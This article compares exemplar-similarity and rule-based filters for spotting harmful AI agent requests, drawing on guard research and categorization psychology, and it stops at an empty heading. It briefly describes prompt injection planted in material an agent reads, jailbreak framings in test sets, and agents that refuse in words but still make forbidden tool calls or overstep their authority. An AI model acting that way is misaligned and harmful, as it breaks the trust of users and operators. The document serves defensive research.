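# Recognizing harmful agent requests by similarity to examples or by reasoning from rules

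## What has to be recognized, and two ways to recognize it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money, and it usually takes several such steps to finish a task. Some users ask agents to do harmful things, and agents sometimes propose harmful actions that no user wanted. Developers respond by training the agent to refuse, or by adding a filter, which is a second, often much smaller model that judges whether each request is harmful before the agent acts.

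A filter can judge a new request by its similarity to stored examples of harmful and harmless requests, or by applying the rules of a written policy. Psychologists have studied the same choice in human categorization for half a century. Which method works better depends first on what the filter has to recognize, and for agents that is less obvious than it seems.

### From chat messages to agent actions

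An agent request is either an instruction to an AI system that can act through tools or a single action that the system proposes to take. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer records. If a support manager asks for a summary of last month's complaints, and the agent writes one inside the records system, where only authorized staff can open it, the task is harmless. If the agent instead emails the same records to an address outside the company, without approval from anyone entitled to give it, the company has a data leak. Both tasks start with the same database query, and the two instructions could share most of their words, but the tasks differ in where the data goes and who allowed it.

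A chat filter can often manage with the message alone. An agent filter needs more, and Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write its task as a function:

y = f(a, H, u, T)

Here a is the action the agent proposes, H is the earlier actions and their results, u is the user's request, T is the description of the available tools, and y is the verdict. In the customer-records case, a would be the call to the email tool, with its recipient and attachment, and H would show that the attachment came from the customer database.

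Other designs take similar inputs. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full arguments of the proposed call. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer screen, also receives the current state of the interface. It can return "unrelated" as well as "allowed" or "unsafe", so it can stop an action that looks innocent but does not serve the instruction. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *StepGuard* that the history may contain something dangerous, such as a malicious instruction planted in a web page, while the agent's next action is safe because the agent ignored it. A filter that reacts to alarming text anywhere in the history would block that safe action.

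None of these input lists has a separate entry for permissions, a gap that Li and Zhao (2026) consider fundamental in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They argue that a classifier can learn to spot harmful content because the harm lies in the text itself. An action, however, is harmful when it uses more authority than the user granted, and the action doesn't show what the user granted. For example, the command to delete user 7731 is the same string whether or not anyone approved the deletion. They conclude that this kind of safety has to come from a mechanical check outside the model. The argument is strong against filters that see only the text of a request, but weaker where the operator writes the grant into the policy or the tool description, because the filter then has at least part of the missing information.

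An agent can also exceed its authority partway through a task. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is authorized to summarize emails but starts writing and sending replies. This would exceed its authority even if every reply were polite and accurate.

Two studies give direct evidence that good behavior in text does not carry over to actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models on scenarios from six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and collected 17,420 usable results. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorization first, the study found 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and reports that, in some cases, behavior with tools did not match the refusal for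 as many as 66% of the requests refused in chat. Both studies measured the agents' own refusals, not separate filters, but they are a reason to distrust any safety score based only on chat.

### Topic, action and intention

A classifier might detect any of three things: a dangerous topic, a harmful requested action, or a harmful intention in the person asking. These don't always occur together. An employee who asks what the law requires after a leak of customer data raises a dangerous topic but requests no harmful action. An employee who asks an agent to send customer records to an outside contractor, wrongly believing that the contract allows it, requests a harmful action without a harmful intention. Someone who plans to sell the data next month may begin by asking for an ordinary internal summary.

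Topic is the easiest of the three to detect and the least useful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2, Meta's chat model at the time, fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt. The classifier instructions in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) include the distinction that such refusals miss, which is that a prompt about a sensitive topic is usually safe, but one that promotes or enables the harm is not.

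Newer models still blur these distinctions. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to judge the same texts separately for offensive surface expression, harmful intention, and usable guidance for causing harm. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts that broke the surface criterion but only 33% of those that broke the intention criterion. The models often gave a text the same verdict under the intention and guidance criteria even when these called for opposite verdicts, probably because they were responding to a general impression of harmfulness. The reference labels came from another model's scores and fixed formulas, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

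Intention poses a different problem because the filter cannot observe it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, sorts prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from their text alone, but calls this judgment "relatively subjective". For example, a security tester and a thief could both type the same request to exploit a buffer overflow, a common type of software flaw. Intention can still be worth recording separately. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) propose giving each conversation one label for intent and another for harmful content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the model refuses, and a company may want its security team to know.

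The requested action is the best thing to recognize in a request to an agent, because the action does the damage and a filter can stop it. The topic of the request and the intention behind it are evidence about the action.

### Two strategies

The first strategy judges a new request by the stored case it most resembles. The operator keeps a collection of past requests, called exemplars, each labeled harmful or harmless. To compare a new request with them, the system converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that related texts lie close together. A classifier that decides from a text's embedding is called an embedding classifier. An instruction to mail the client list to a private account would probably land near an exemplar about forwarding customer data to a personal address, although the two share few words, so the filter would block it. Nobody has to explain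 why the stored cases are harmful, and the operator can extend the filter by adding another example. However, the internal summary and the outside transfer may also lie close together, which would make them hard for the filter to tell apart.

The second strategy is to determine which condition of a policy the request meets. The operator writes rules, for example that no customer records may leave the company without the data owner's approval. A policy classifier, a language model given these rules, then judges whether the request violates them. Only the features named in a rule matter, so friendly wording or a resemblance to routine tasks should not affect the judgment. But somebody must have thought of the condition and written it down, and the classifier must be able to establish the facts. In this example, it must determine whether the address is outside the company and whether the data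 owner has approved.

Four kinds of case are hard for one strategy or both:

- A user can reword a harmful request so that it no longer looks like the known ones.
- Two requests can be nearly identical in topic and wording and differ only in purpose or permission.
- Harm can arise from a combination of steps, as when an agent copies customer records to a shared folder and later opens that folder to the public.
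- A request can belong to a kind of harm that no stored example covers and no author of the policy foresaw.

### How to read the scores

Many classifiers give each request a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the filter blocks the request. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. The false-block rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but can't lower either. The invented counts below show one filter at two thresholds on 1,000 requests, and then on a test set with a different mix of requests.

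| Test set | Threshold | Harmful: caught / missed | Harmless: blocked / allowed | Recall | False-block rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful, 950 harmless | 0.8 | 30 / 20 | 19 / 931 | 60% | 2% | 0.61 |
| 50 harmful, 950 harmless | 0.5 | 45 / 5 | 95 / 855 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 500 harmful, 500 harmless | 0.5 | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked requests that were harmful. In the first row the filter blocked 49 requests, 30 of them harmful, so precision is 30/49, or 61%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number caught, divided by the sum of twice the number caught, the number missed and the number wrongly blocked. Here that is 60/(60 + 20 + 19) = 0.61. In the second row the filter catches more harmful requests, but its F1 falls because 95 of its 140 blocks are mistakes. The third row has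 the same recall and false-block rate as the second, and its F1 is nearly double only because half the test cases are harmful. F1 scores are not comparable between test sets with different proportions of harmful requests, and a filter with a high F1 on a balanced set can still block enough harmless requests to annoy users in ordinary use.

AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But an operator has to run the filter at one threshold, and a classifier with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a false-block rate that users will tolerate.

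Recall alone can be very misleading because it doesn't count false alarms. Mou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a guard on steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads while it works on a harmless task. GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe steps, but its accuracy was only 56%, which means it also flagged about 62% of the 868 safe ones.

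### What the public test sets contain

Three of the most common test sets contain both harmful and harmless chat prompts. WildGuardTest comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) and has 1,725 items. A language model generated most of them, and three people labeled each one. Of the 1,699 prompts with a settled label, 754 are harmful, and many of the prompts hide their core request behind a jailbreak, a framing meant to get past safety training. The annotators' agreement on prompt harm was moderate (0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a difference of a point or two between filters may mean little. ToxicChat, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew from a public chatbot demo, has 10,166 real user inputs. Only 7.1% are toxic, which is closer to ordinary traffic, but its labels mark toxicity rather than harmful action. XSTest is a small, handmade set of 250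 safe prompts and 200 unsafe contrasts, most of which are minimal edits of a safe prompt.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* averages F1 across these three sets with equal weight, although about 44% of the prompts are harmful in each of two sets and 7% in the third. The average is convenient for ranking products, but it is hard to interpret in any other way.

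Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compiled HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, to test whether attacks can make models misbehave. It contains no harmless requests, so it can measure a filter's recall but not its false-block rate, and a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly.

AgentHarm, from Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), is the only one of the five sets built for agents. It has 110 basic tasks, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and the hints, across 11 categories of harm and 104 simulated tools. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful task is to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to the consular office. These come close to matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request share topic and form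 but differ in what is requested. However, the wording often reveals which task is harmful, because the designers wanted explicitly malicious tasks and left out dual-use ones. Zheng and colleagues go further in their training data for StepGuard by generating safe and unsafe continuations from the same history, along with harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that a tool's name cannot serve as a clue.

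Most of the evidence on both strategies still comes from chat prompts. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which test text. How much this matters depends on where the harm comes from. In tests by Mou and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, Meta's chat filter, caught 81% of unsafe steps on AgentHarm but 22% on AgentDojo. Qwen3Guard, a similar filter from Alibaba, fell from 85% to 2%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used a different setup and found a smaller drop for Llama Guard 3, from 85% of a curated set of violations to 54% of AgentDojo attacks, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. The filters probably do worse on AgentDojo because the user's request is harmless and the harm enters later, through what the agent reads, whereas in AgentHarm the request itself is malicious and a chat filter can read it.

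## How people categorize by remembered examples and by rules

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and others showed that people don't sort things into most everyday categories by definition, as psychologists had long assumed. A figure counts as a triangle if it has three straight sides, but nobody could find a list of conditions that fits all dogs and nothing else. People also treat some dogs as better examples than others.

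Murphy (2002), in the textbook chapter *Theories*, describes the accounts that replaced definitions. On the prototype view, a person stores one summary of each category as a list of weighted features. An animal that eats meat and wears a collar earns a few points toward being a dog, but without the shape or the bark it stays below the required total. On the exemplar view, a person's concept of a dog is the set of dogs they remember, with no stored summary, and a new animal is a dog if it resembles those dogs enough.

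A filter that measures the distance from a request's embedding to a class average works like the prototype view, and one that uses a nearest-neighbor classifier works like the exemplar view. Psychologists have expressed the exemplar view in formulas, which can be used to calculate the verdict a given collection of cases should produce.

### How similarities add up to a verdict

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the first influential version, the context model, in 1978. It compares two cases feature by feature. Similarity starts at 1, a matching feature leaves it unchanged, and each mismatch multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. Two mismatches of 0.2 each give a similarity of 0.04. Because mismatches multiply, one important difference can outweigh many shared features.

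Robert Nosofsky extended the model in the 1980s to features that vary by degree, such as size. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets out the core of this generalized context model. With attention weights included, it has three steps:

Distance: d(x, y) = c · Σ w |x − y|, summed over the features

Similarity: s(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y))

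Choice: P(harmful) = summed similarity of x to the harmful exemplars / summed similarity of x to all exemplars

Here x is the new case and y is a stored one. The attention weights w add up to 1 and determine how much each feature counts. The sensitivity c determines how fast similarity falls with distance. The function exp(−d) equals 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as the distance d grows. Since exp(−a − b) equals exp(−a) times exp(−b), adding the distances on each feature multiplies the similarities, as in Medin and Schaffer's model.

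Suppose a filter describes each agent request by three yes/no features: it involves customer records, it sends something outside the company, and it lacks permission. The filter has stored one harmful exemplar with all three features, written (1,1,1), and one harmless exemplar with none of them, (0,0,0). The new request, the support manager's internal summary, involves customer records but stays inside the company and has permission, so it is (1,0,0). Let c be 3.

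With equal weights, the summary differs from the harmful exemplar on two features, so the distance is 3 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 2 and the similarity is exp(−2), or 0.135. It differs from the harmless exemplar on one feature, which gives a distance of 1 and a similarity of 0.368. The probability of "harmful" is 0.135/(0.135 + 0.368), or 27%. The table repeats the calculation with other weights.

| Weights (records, outside, no permission) | Distance to harmful / harmless exemplar | Similarity to harmful / harmless exemplar | Probability of "harmful" |
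|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 0.135 / 0.368 | 27% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 0.549 / 0.091 | 86% |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.7 / 0.3 | 0.067 / 0.741 | 8% |

Every row uses the same stored cases and the same new request, so any difference in the verdict comes from the weights. A filter that gives the most weight to the topic would block the manager's harmless summary, while one that gives the most weight to the destination would allow it.

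Changing the weights can't fix every mistake, though. Suppose records may leave the company with permission, and staff may use them internally without asking. Then an approved transfer (1,1,0) and an unapproved internal summary (1,0,1) are both harmless. With only the two stored exemplars, the model rates a request as more likely harmful than not whenever the weights of the features it has add up to more than one half. To get both requests right, the weights on "records" and "outside" must total less than half, and so must the weights on "records" and "no permission". Those two totals together include all three weights, which add up to 1, so they can't both be less than half. The operator has to store another example. At equal weights, adding the approved transfer as a harmless exemplar lowers its own probability of "harmful" from 73% to 24%.

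The mix of stored cases matters too, because the model adds up similarities. If the operator stores the harmful exemplar five times, the manager's summary rises from 27% to 65% at equal weights, even though the copies add no new information about summaries. The score also depends on the sensitivity, c. With equal weights and one copy of each exemplar, it is 42% at c = 1 and 3% at c = 10. At very high values of c, the closest exemplar outweighs all the others, and the model becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier.

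Remembering individual cases can produce behavior that looks like abstraction. In 1977 Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth taught people to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs, using age, education and marital status. People were then most confident when classifying two typical descriptions they had never seen, but they best recognized the descriptions that had appeared most often. Other researchers concluded that people had stored something more abstract alongside the individual cases. Nosofsky applied the context model with one adjustable number and no stored averages. Its predictions ranked the test descriptions almost as people's ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.95 for club membership and 0.94 for recognition. In the model, the typical descriptions were easy to classify because they resembled many members of their own club and few of the other. A filter could therefore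 handle typical requests well without having learned a rule.

### Rules, exceptions and strict matching

Rule models make a different assumption about what people store. In 1994, Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley proposed RULEX, short for "rule plus exception", in which a learner first tries a simple rule on one feature. If the rule works for most cases but not all, the learner keeps it and memorizes the exceptions, often as partial descriptions. Someone learning to recognize data leaks might begin with "anything sent outside is harmful". After discovering that approved transfers are fine, they could add "unless there is permission" without needing to remember any complete case.

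Different learners can settle on different rules, which gives a way to test RULEX. The three researchers taught 227 people two categories that Medin and Schaffer had designed. The nine training items each had four two-valued features, and no single feature sorted all nine correctly. After 16 rounds of training, people classified seven new items, so there were 128 possible patterns of answers. About 14% of people gave exactly the pattern that follows from a rule on the first feature, and 13% gave the one that follows from a rule on the third. Such patterns can't be seen in averages over the whole group. RULEX reproduced them fairly well, while an exemplar model with the same weights for everybody failed badly.

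Even if both kinds of model can fit the average verdicts, *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) distinguishes them by how a mind or machine compares a new case with what it has stored. A rule requires a strict match, so its condition either holds or doesn't, while similarity allows partial matches of varying closeness. A rule's condition is also more abstract than the case it applies to. For example, "If it barks and is furry, it is a dog" leaves out size, color and teeth, whereas a remembered dog is about as detailed as the new animal.

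A strict match to a specific case is plain lookup, as with a list of banned messages, and can't generalize to anything new. Some prototype theories instead propose a partial match to an abstract description. Hahn and Chater add that abstraction is relative. A stored case can be quite abstract, such as a sentence remembered by its grammatical structure, so evidence of abstract knowledge is not necessarily evidence of rules.

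Hahn and Chater also argue that the distinction between rules and similarity isn't empty, even though any rule can be presented as a measure of similarity. The distance between two cases would be 0 if the rule gives them the same verdict and 1 if it doesn't. They reply that real similarity depends on shared properties, comes in degrees and is greatest for identical cases, whereas this measure has no degrees and treats all cases with the same verdict as identical.

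A system doesn't necessarily use a rule just because the rule describes what it does. A driver who stops at a red light acts on knowledge of the traffic rules, whereas planets move as Newton's laws describe without any knowledge of them. By this standard, a typical neural network trained only on labeled examples uses neither rules nor similarity, because it doesn't compare the input with a stored rule or a stored case. A policy classifier is given a rule, but only tests can show whether it matches the conditions strictly or reacts to a general resemblance between the request and the policy's wording.

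Hahn and Chater doubt that any single experiment can decide between rules and similarity in general, because so much depends on which rules and similarities a theory assumes. They consider extrapolation strong evidence against stored cases. For example, people who had learned to hold a button down longer for larger stimuli held it longer still for stimuli larger than any they had seen, and no remembered case contains that response. But a very simple neural network could do the same, so the result doesn't establish that people used a rule.

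Even when the two methods produce the same verdicts, they differ in how a system learns, how it handles noise and how easily someone can change it. An operator who edits a rule changes every verdict that depends on it, while adding an exemplar mostly affects similar cases.

### One process or two

Emmanuel Pothos argued in 2005 that rules are only an extreme form of similarity. A judgment counts as a rule when one property or a small subset of them decides it, and as overall similarity when most of the relevant properties count about equally. Many judgments fall between the two, and Pothos would call them neither. For example, if the generalized context model puts all the weight in the customer-records example on "sent outside", nothing else about the request affects the result, and the model behaves much like a rule about destinations.

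Pothos also used the continuum to explain why rules feel more certain. A person checks only one property to decide whether an object is red, but has to consider size, shape, material and function to decide whether it is a telephone, and each check adds some doubt.

Ashby and Casale (2005) argued that the two kinds of category learning rely on separate mental systems rather than a single process. They took dissociations, where a change affects one kind of learning but not the other, as strong evidence for this view.

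*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) treats categorizing by rules and by similarity as special cases of Bayesian inference. A learner considers many hypotheses about what a category contains and weighs each by how well it explains the examples. The probability that a new item belongs to the category is the total probability of all the hypotheses that include it. When many hypotheses remain plausible, this probability rises with the number of them the item fits, and the result looks like graded similarity. When one hypothesis dominates, the learner includes only the items that fit it, and the result looks like a rule.

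Tenenbaum illustrates this with a guessing game using the numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose a learner sees that 16 belongs to a hidden category and initially finds "even numbers" and "powers of two from 2 to 64" equally plausible. There are 50 even numbers and 6 such powers, so a random draw from the category produces 16 with probability 1/50 under the first hypothesis and 1/6 under the second. The odds favor powers of two by about 8 to 1, which leaves some doubt. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the odds are (50/6)⁴, or more than 4,800 to 1. The three additional examples are enough for the learner to accept 32 and reject 10 with near certainty.

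This theory explains why attention should narrow to a few properties in one situation and spread over many in another, which Pothos's continuum does not explain. But it requires a list of hypotheses to start with. A learner who never considers powers of two cannot discover them by counting examples, and a filter that cannot represent permission could not infer a rule about permission from any number of labeled requests. The dispute over whether people use one system or two is about the human mind, and the designer of a filter does not need to settle it.

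### Resemblance pulls even when people know the rule

In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested whether people who have a perfect rule still respond to resemblance. Their participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. In one version, an animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. All others were Diggers, and neck and tail length didn't matter. People practiced the rule on eight animals and then saw eight new ones. Each new animal was identical to a practiced one except that it had gained or lost its spots.

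For half of the twins, this change also changed the correct category. A practiced animal with six legs, a round body and no spots has only one Builder feature, so it is a Digger. Its twin with spots has two, so it is a Builder, even though it looks like a familiar Digger. People were slower or less accurate, or both, on the twins whose category had changed. If they had only been applying the rule, they should have classified both kinds of twin equally well.

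Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found two flaws in this design. Some of the easy twins had all three features of their category and could be classified by checking any two, but none of the misleading twins had all three. The spots also came last in the rule, so someone who checked the features in order could stop after two for every easy twin but needed the third for every misleading one. The misleading twins might therefore have been harder to classify for reasons unrelated to memory.

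Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the experiment with 24 students, who had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout. When they controlled for both flaws, the effect disappeared. It came back in a second experiment, with twins that looked more like the practiced animals, and appeared again in a third, even when the drawings showed the animals' parts separately. Old examples do influence how people categorize new animals, but it seems they do so only when the new animal closely resembles an old one.

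A later experiment with 190 students and the same kind of animals measured how much resemblance can affect classification. With very similar twins, the error rate was 38 percentage points higher on misleading twins than on easy ones, and with less similar twins it was 12 points higher. The effect was also larger when people had practiced many times on a few animals than when they had seen many animals briefly. Resemblance also slowed the 68 students who classified every misleading twin correctly. They must have been following the rule, yet their correct answers took 1,685 milliseconds on misleading twins and 1,422 on easy ones.

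Under the "two out of three" rule, an animal with more Builder features is more likely to be a Builder and also looks more like one, so paying attention to resemblance makes some sense in this task. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, removed this reason in four experiments with simple rules, where similarity depended entirely on features that the rule didn't mention.

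*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes two of these experiments in detail. The rule named three features that an object needed to belong to the category, for example a central cross, a curly line on top and inverted triangles on either side. Participants saw 12 objects that fit the rule, three times each, and then judged 96 new ones, half of which fit the rule. Whether or not they fit the rule, half of the new objects shared irrelevant features with the earlier examples, such as body shape. Anyone who judged by resemblance alone would therefore have been right 50% of the time.

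People's average error rates were between 5% and 9%, so they were clearly using the rule. But they accepted objects that fit the rule faster when the objects also looked like the earlier examples. This effect lasted throughout the experiment, even when people received feedback after every answer. A hybrid model that could use either the rule or stored examples, by contrast, learned from the same feedback to avoid the examples. Hahn and colleagues concluded that the influence of similarity is mandatory and outside conscious control.

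People made these judgments quickly and about drawings, so the results can't predict how a language model will apply a written policy. They do show that someone can understand the right rule and follow it nearly always while irrelevant resemblance still affects their judgment. They also suggest looking for this problem in a filter by testing requests that closely match a familiar case except for the one feature that changes the verdict. A test set made only of clear violations and ordinary tasks would miss it.

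### A pizza that looks like a coin

Lance Rips reported in 1989 a case in which people seemed to put an object in a different category from the one they judged it most similar to. Participants imagined a round object three inches across, a size halfway between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they thought possible. One group judged it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, while another group judged it more likely to be a pizza. Quarters are all the same size but pizzas vary, so a three-inch pizza is odd but a three-inch quarter is close to impossible. The argument is that people can't be categorizing by similarity if they can consider an object more similar to one category and still place it in the other.

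Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994 and found the split only when people had to put the reasons for their decision into words, as Stewart and Chater (2002) report in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*. The replications also suggested that people chose the more variable category only when their spoken comments showed that they had noticed the difference in variability. Rips's result therefore depends on thinking aloud, at least for this kind of material. Because the study is about people, only tests of classifiers can show whether writing out their reasoning before the verdict has a similar effect.

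The limit may not hold for every kind of category. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* describes an experiment in which people learned to sort unfamiliar shapes that had both necessary and merely characteristic features. Contrary to Smith and Sloman's suggestion, the participants relied on a necessary feature.

Stewart and Chater tested the same question with categories that people learn by looking. In their first experiment, 64 students learned two categories of circles, each circle with a dot on its edge. The dots' positions had a standard deviation of 11 degrees in the tight category and 28 degrees in the wide one. The students then classified a dot exactly halfway between the nearest members of the two categories. When they had seen the examples one at a time, they tended to put this dot in the tight category, as an exemplar model predicts. When the experimenters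 made the difference in spread more noticeable, students tended to choose the wide category instead. Further experiments varied the categories' relative spread and produced shifts in classification that neither an exemplar model nor a model of category distributions could explain.

Nosofsky and Mark Johansen argued in 2000 that an exemplar model can handle the pizza as well, if each category has its own sensitivity. As an invented example, suppose a person remembers three 1-inch quarters and three pizzas of 5, 9 and 13 inches. A new 3-inch object differs by 2 inches from each quarter and by 2, 6 and 10 inches from the pizzas. With a sensitivity c of 0.5 for both categories, the summed similarity is 1.10 for quarters and 0.42 for pizzas, so the probability of "pizza" is 28%. If c is 2 for quarters, because an object of the wrong size is unlikely to be a quarter, their sum falls to 0.05 and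 the probability of "pizza" rises to 89%.

Nosofsky and Johansen also denied that people's similarity ratings reveal what an exemplar model computes. In a follow-up study by Rips and Allan Collins, people saw a chart of daily temperatures from February and August, with one peak for each month. They judged the temperatures at the peaks most likely to belong to the set, but rated temperatures in the middle as most similar to it. An exemplar model gives the peaks the highest summed similarity, so it predicts the judgments of membership. People therefore do not compute summed similarity when they rate how similar a value is to a whole category.

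The reply works, but the extra sensitivity comes from knowledge about coins, which a system would have to acquire somehow. In practice, if routine harmless requests form a tight cluster and harmful ones are scattered, a similarity filter with a single value of c will tend to allow a new request that lies halfway between them. An operator could correct this by requiring a closer match before the filter treats a request as routine.

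### What decides which features count

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a more basic objection in 1972. Any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar is empty until someone specifies in what respects. Goodman's example was luggage at an airport, where which bags are alike depends entirely on what the person comparing them cares about. A bystander may group the bags by shape and color, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

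The respects in which people judge things similar can even shift partway through an argument. Murphy describes a study by James Hampton in which people agreed that Big Ben is a clock and that clocks are furniture, but denied that Big Ben is furniture. Big Ben resembles other clocks because it tells the time, whereas clocks resemble furniture because people put them in their homes.

Gregory Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that people's theories about the world determine which shared properties matter when they judge similarity. Plums and lawnmowers share many properties, such as weighing less than a ton, but nobody puts them in one category, because no explanation connects these properties. A theory can also justify a classification that resemblance would not suggest. If a guest at a party jumps into the pool fully dressed, others may conclude that the guest is drunk. They don't have to remember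 a similar case to do so, because they know how alcohol affects judgment.

The customer-records example has the same structure. Two requests may resemble each other in topic, length, politeness, time of day and destination. Destination and permission deserve the most weight because of a theory about harm, which is that customers can suffer when people with no right to their data obtain it. The two stored exemplars don't show this, because they differ on all three features and so fit a rule about topics just as well as a rule about unauthorized transfers.

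Nosofsky and Johansen defended much of the exemplar view. Attention weights can be learned, and an exemplar model with suitable weights reproduces much of the behavior that others had taken as proof of rules. They reanalyzed data from the 227 learners in the RULEX study with a model that allowed five groups of people with different weights. Four groups each concentrated on a single feature, and the fifth divided its attention in the way that gives the best performance. The model accounted for 88% of the variation in how often each pattern of answers occurred, although it contained no rules.

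Gregory Ashby and colleagues taught five people two overlapping categories. The best boundary between the categories was a line with a slope of 0.60, while a simple verbal rule on one dimension corresponds to a flat line with a slope of 0. All five people used a boundary flatter than the best one, which Ashby and colleagues attributed to the influence of the verbal rule. Nosofsky and Johansen showed that an exemplar model also produces a flatter boundary when it gives more weight to the more useful dimension. With equal weights, the slope of its boundary was 0.56. With a weight of only 0.15 on the less useful dimension, the slope fell to 0.13.

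Exemplar models can also account for the role of theories in categorization. Children who learn that a flamingo and a blackbird are both birds expect them to have the same internal organs, even though the blackbird looks more like a bat. An exemplar model can treat the label "bird" as one more feature, giving it a high weight when the question is about organs and a low one when it is about how heavy the animal is.

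Nosofsky and Johansen acknowledged several of this reply's limits. They made some of their additions to the model after seeing the data, and with enough additions it could fit anything. They also restricted their claims to tasks in which people learn from examples and choose their own strategy. In an earlier study, Nosofsky and colleagues had told participants which rule to use, and the exemplar model failed badly while rule models did well. When participants learned the same categories without instructions, the result was the reverse. A policy classifier is closer to the condition in which participants received a rule, and a filter built from labeled requests is closer to the one in which they had only examples.

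ALCOVE, a version of the exemplar model, learns its feature weights from errors. When it labels a case wrongly, it shifts weight toward the features that would have prevented the mistake. It can learn that permission matters only from cases that differ in permission and have different labels. An operator who already understands why leaks do damage can write the permission condition into a rule before the first leak happens.

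Feedback doesn't always teach people to weight features selectively. People learn to do this when they can perceive the features separately, such as the size and color of a shape. Nosofsky and Palmeri found that this learning failed when the features blend together in perception, as the brightness and saturation of a color do. Attention weights can imitate a rule about permission only if the system can weigh permission separately from other features.

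## How embedding classifiers compare a request with stored examples

The encoder, the model that produces embeddings, turns a request into a few hundred numbers. Information about topic, tone, destination and permission is usually spread across all of them, and permission has no separate entry. An embedding classifier can still follow the steps of an exemplar model, but it lacks the named features and adjustable weights of the customer-records example.

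### From a text to a verdict

The operator first runs every stored example through the encoder and keeps the embeddings with their labels. When a request arrives, the same encoder converts it too, and the filter measures how far it lies from each stored case. The usual measure is cosine distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the products, and |u| is the length of u. The distance d is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so d = 1 − u · v.

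Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, and a new request to email customer complaints to a contractor had the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The table uses invented values to compare this request with four stored ones.

| Stored request | Label | Embedding | Distance | 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the client list to a private address | harmful | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.040 | 25.0 |
| Send the approved records to the auditor | harmless | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.064 | 15.6 |
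| Summarize last month's complaints | harmless | (1, 0) | 0.200 | 5.0 |
| Post the customer database online | harmful | (0, 1) | 0.400 | 2.5 |

A nearest-neighbor classifier scores a request using the labels of the k closest stored examples. Suppose k = 3 and one of the three neighbors is harmful. If all three count equally, the score is 0.33. If each is weighted in proportion to 1/distance, and the harmful neighbor has a weight of 25.0 while the others have 15.6 and 5.0, the score is 25.0/(25.0 + 15.6 + 5.0), or 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would allow the request with equal weights and block it with distance weights.

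The weighted vote is close to the choice rule of the generalized context model, but it weights each stored request by 1/d instead of exp(−d), where d is the distance from the new request, and ignores all but the closest ones. Since 1/d grows without limit as d approaches zero, a stored request that is almost identical to the new one can outvote all the others.

### Neighbors, averages and boundaries

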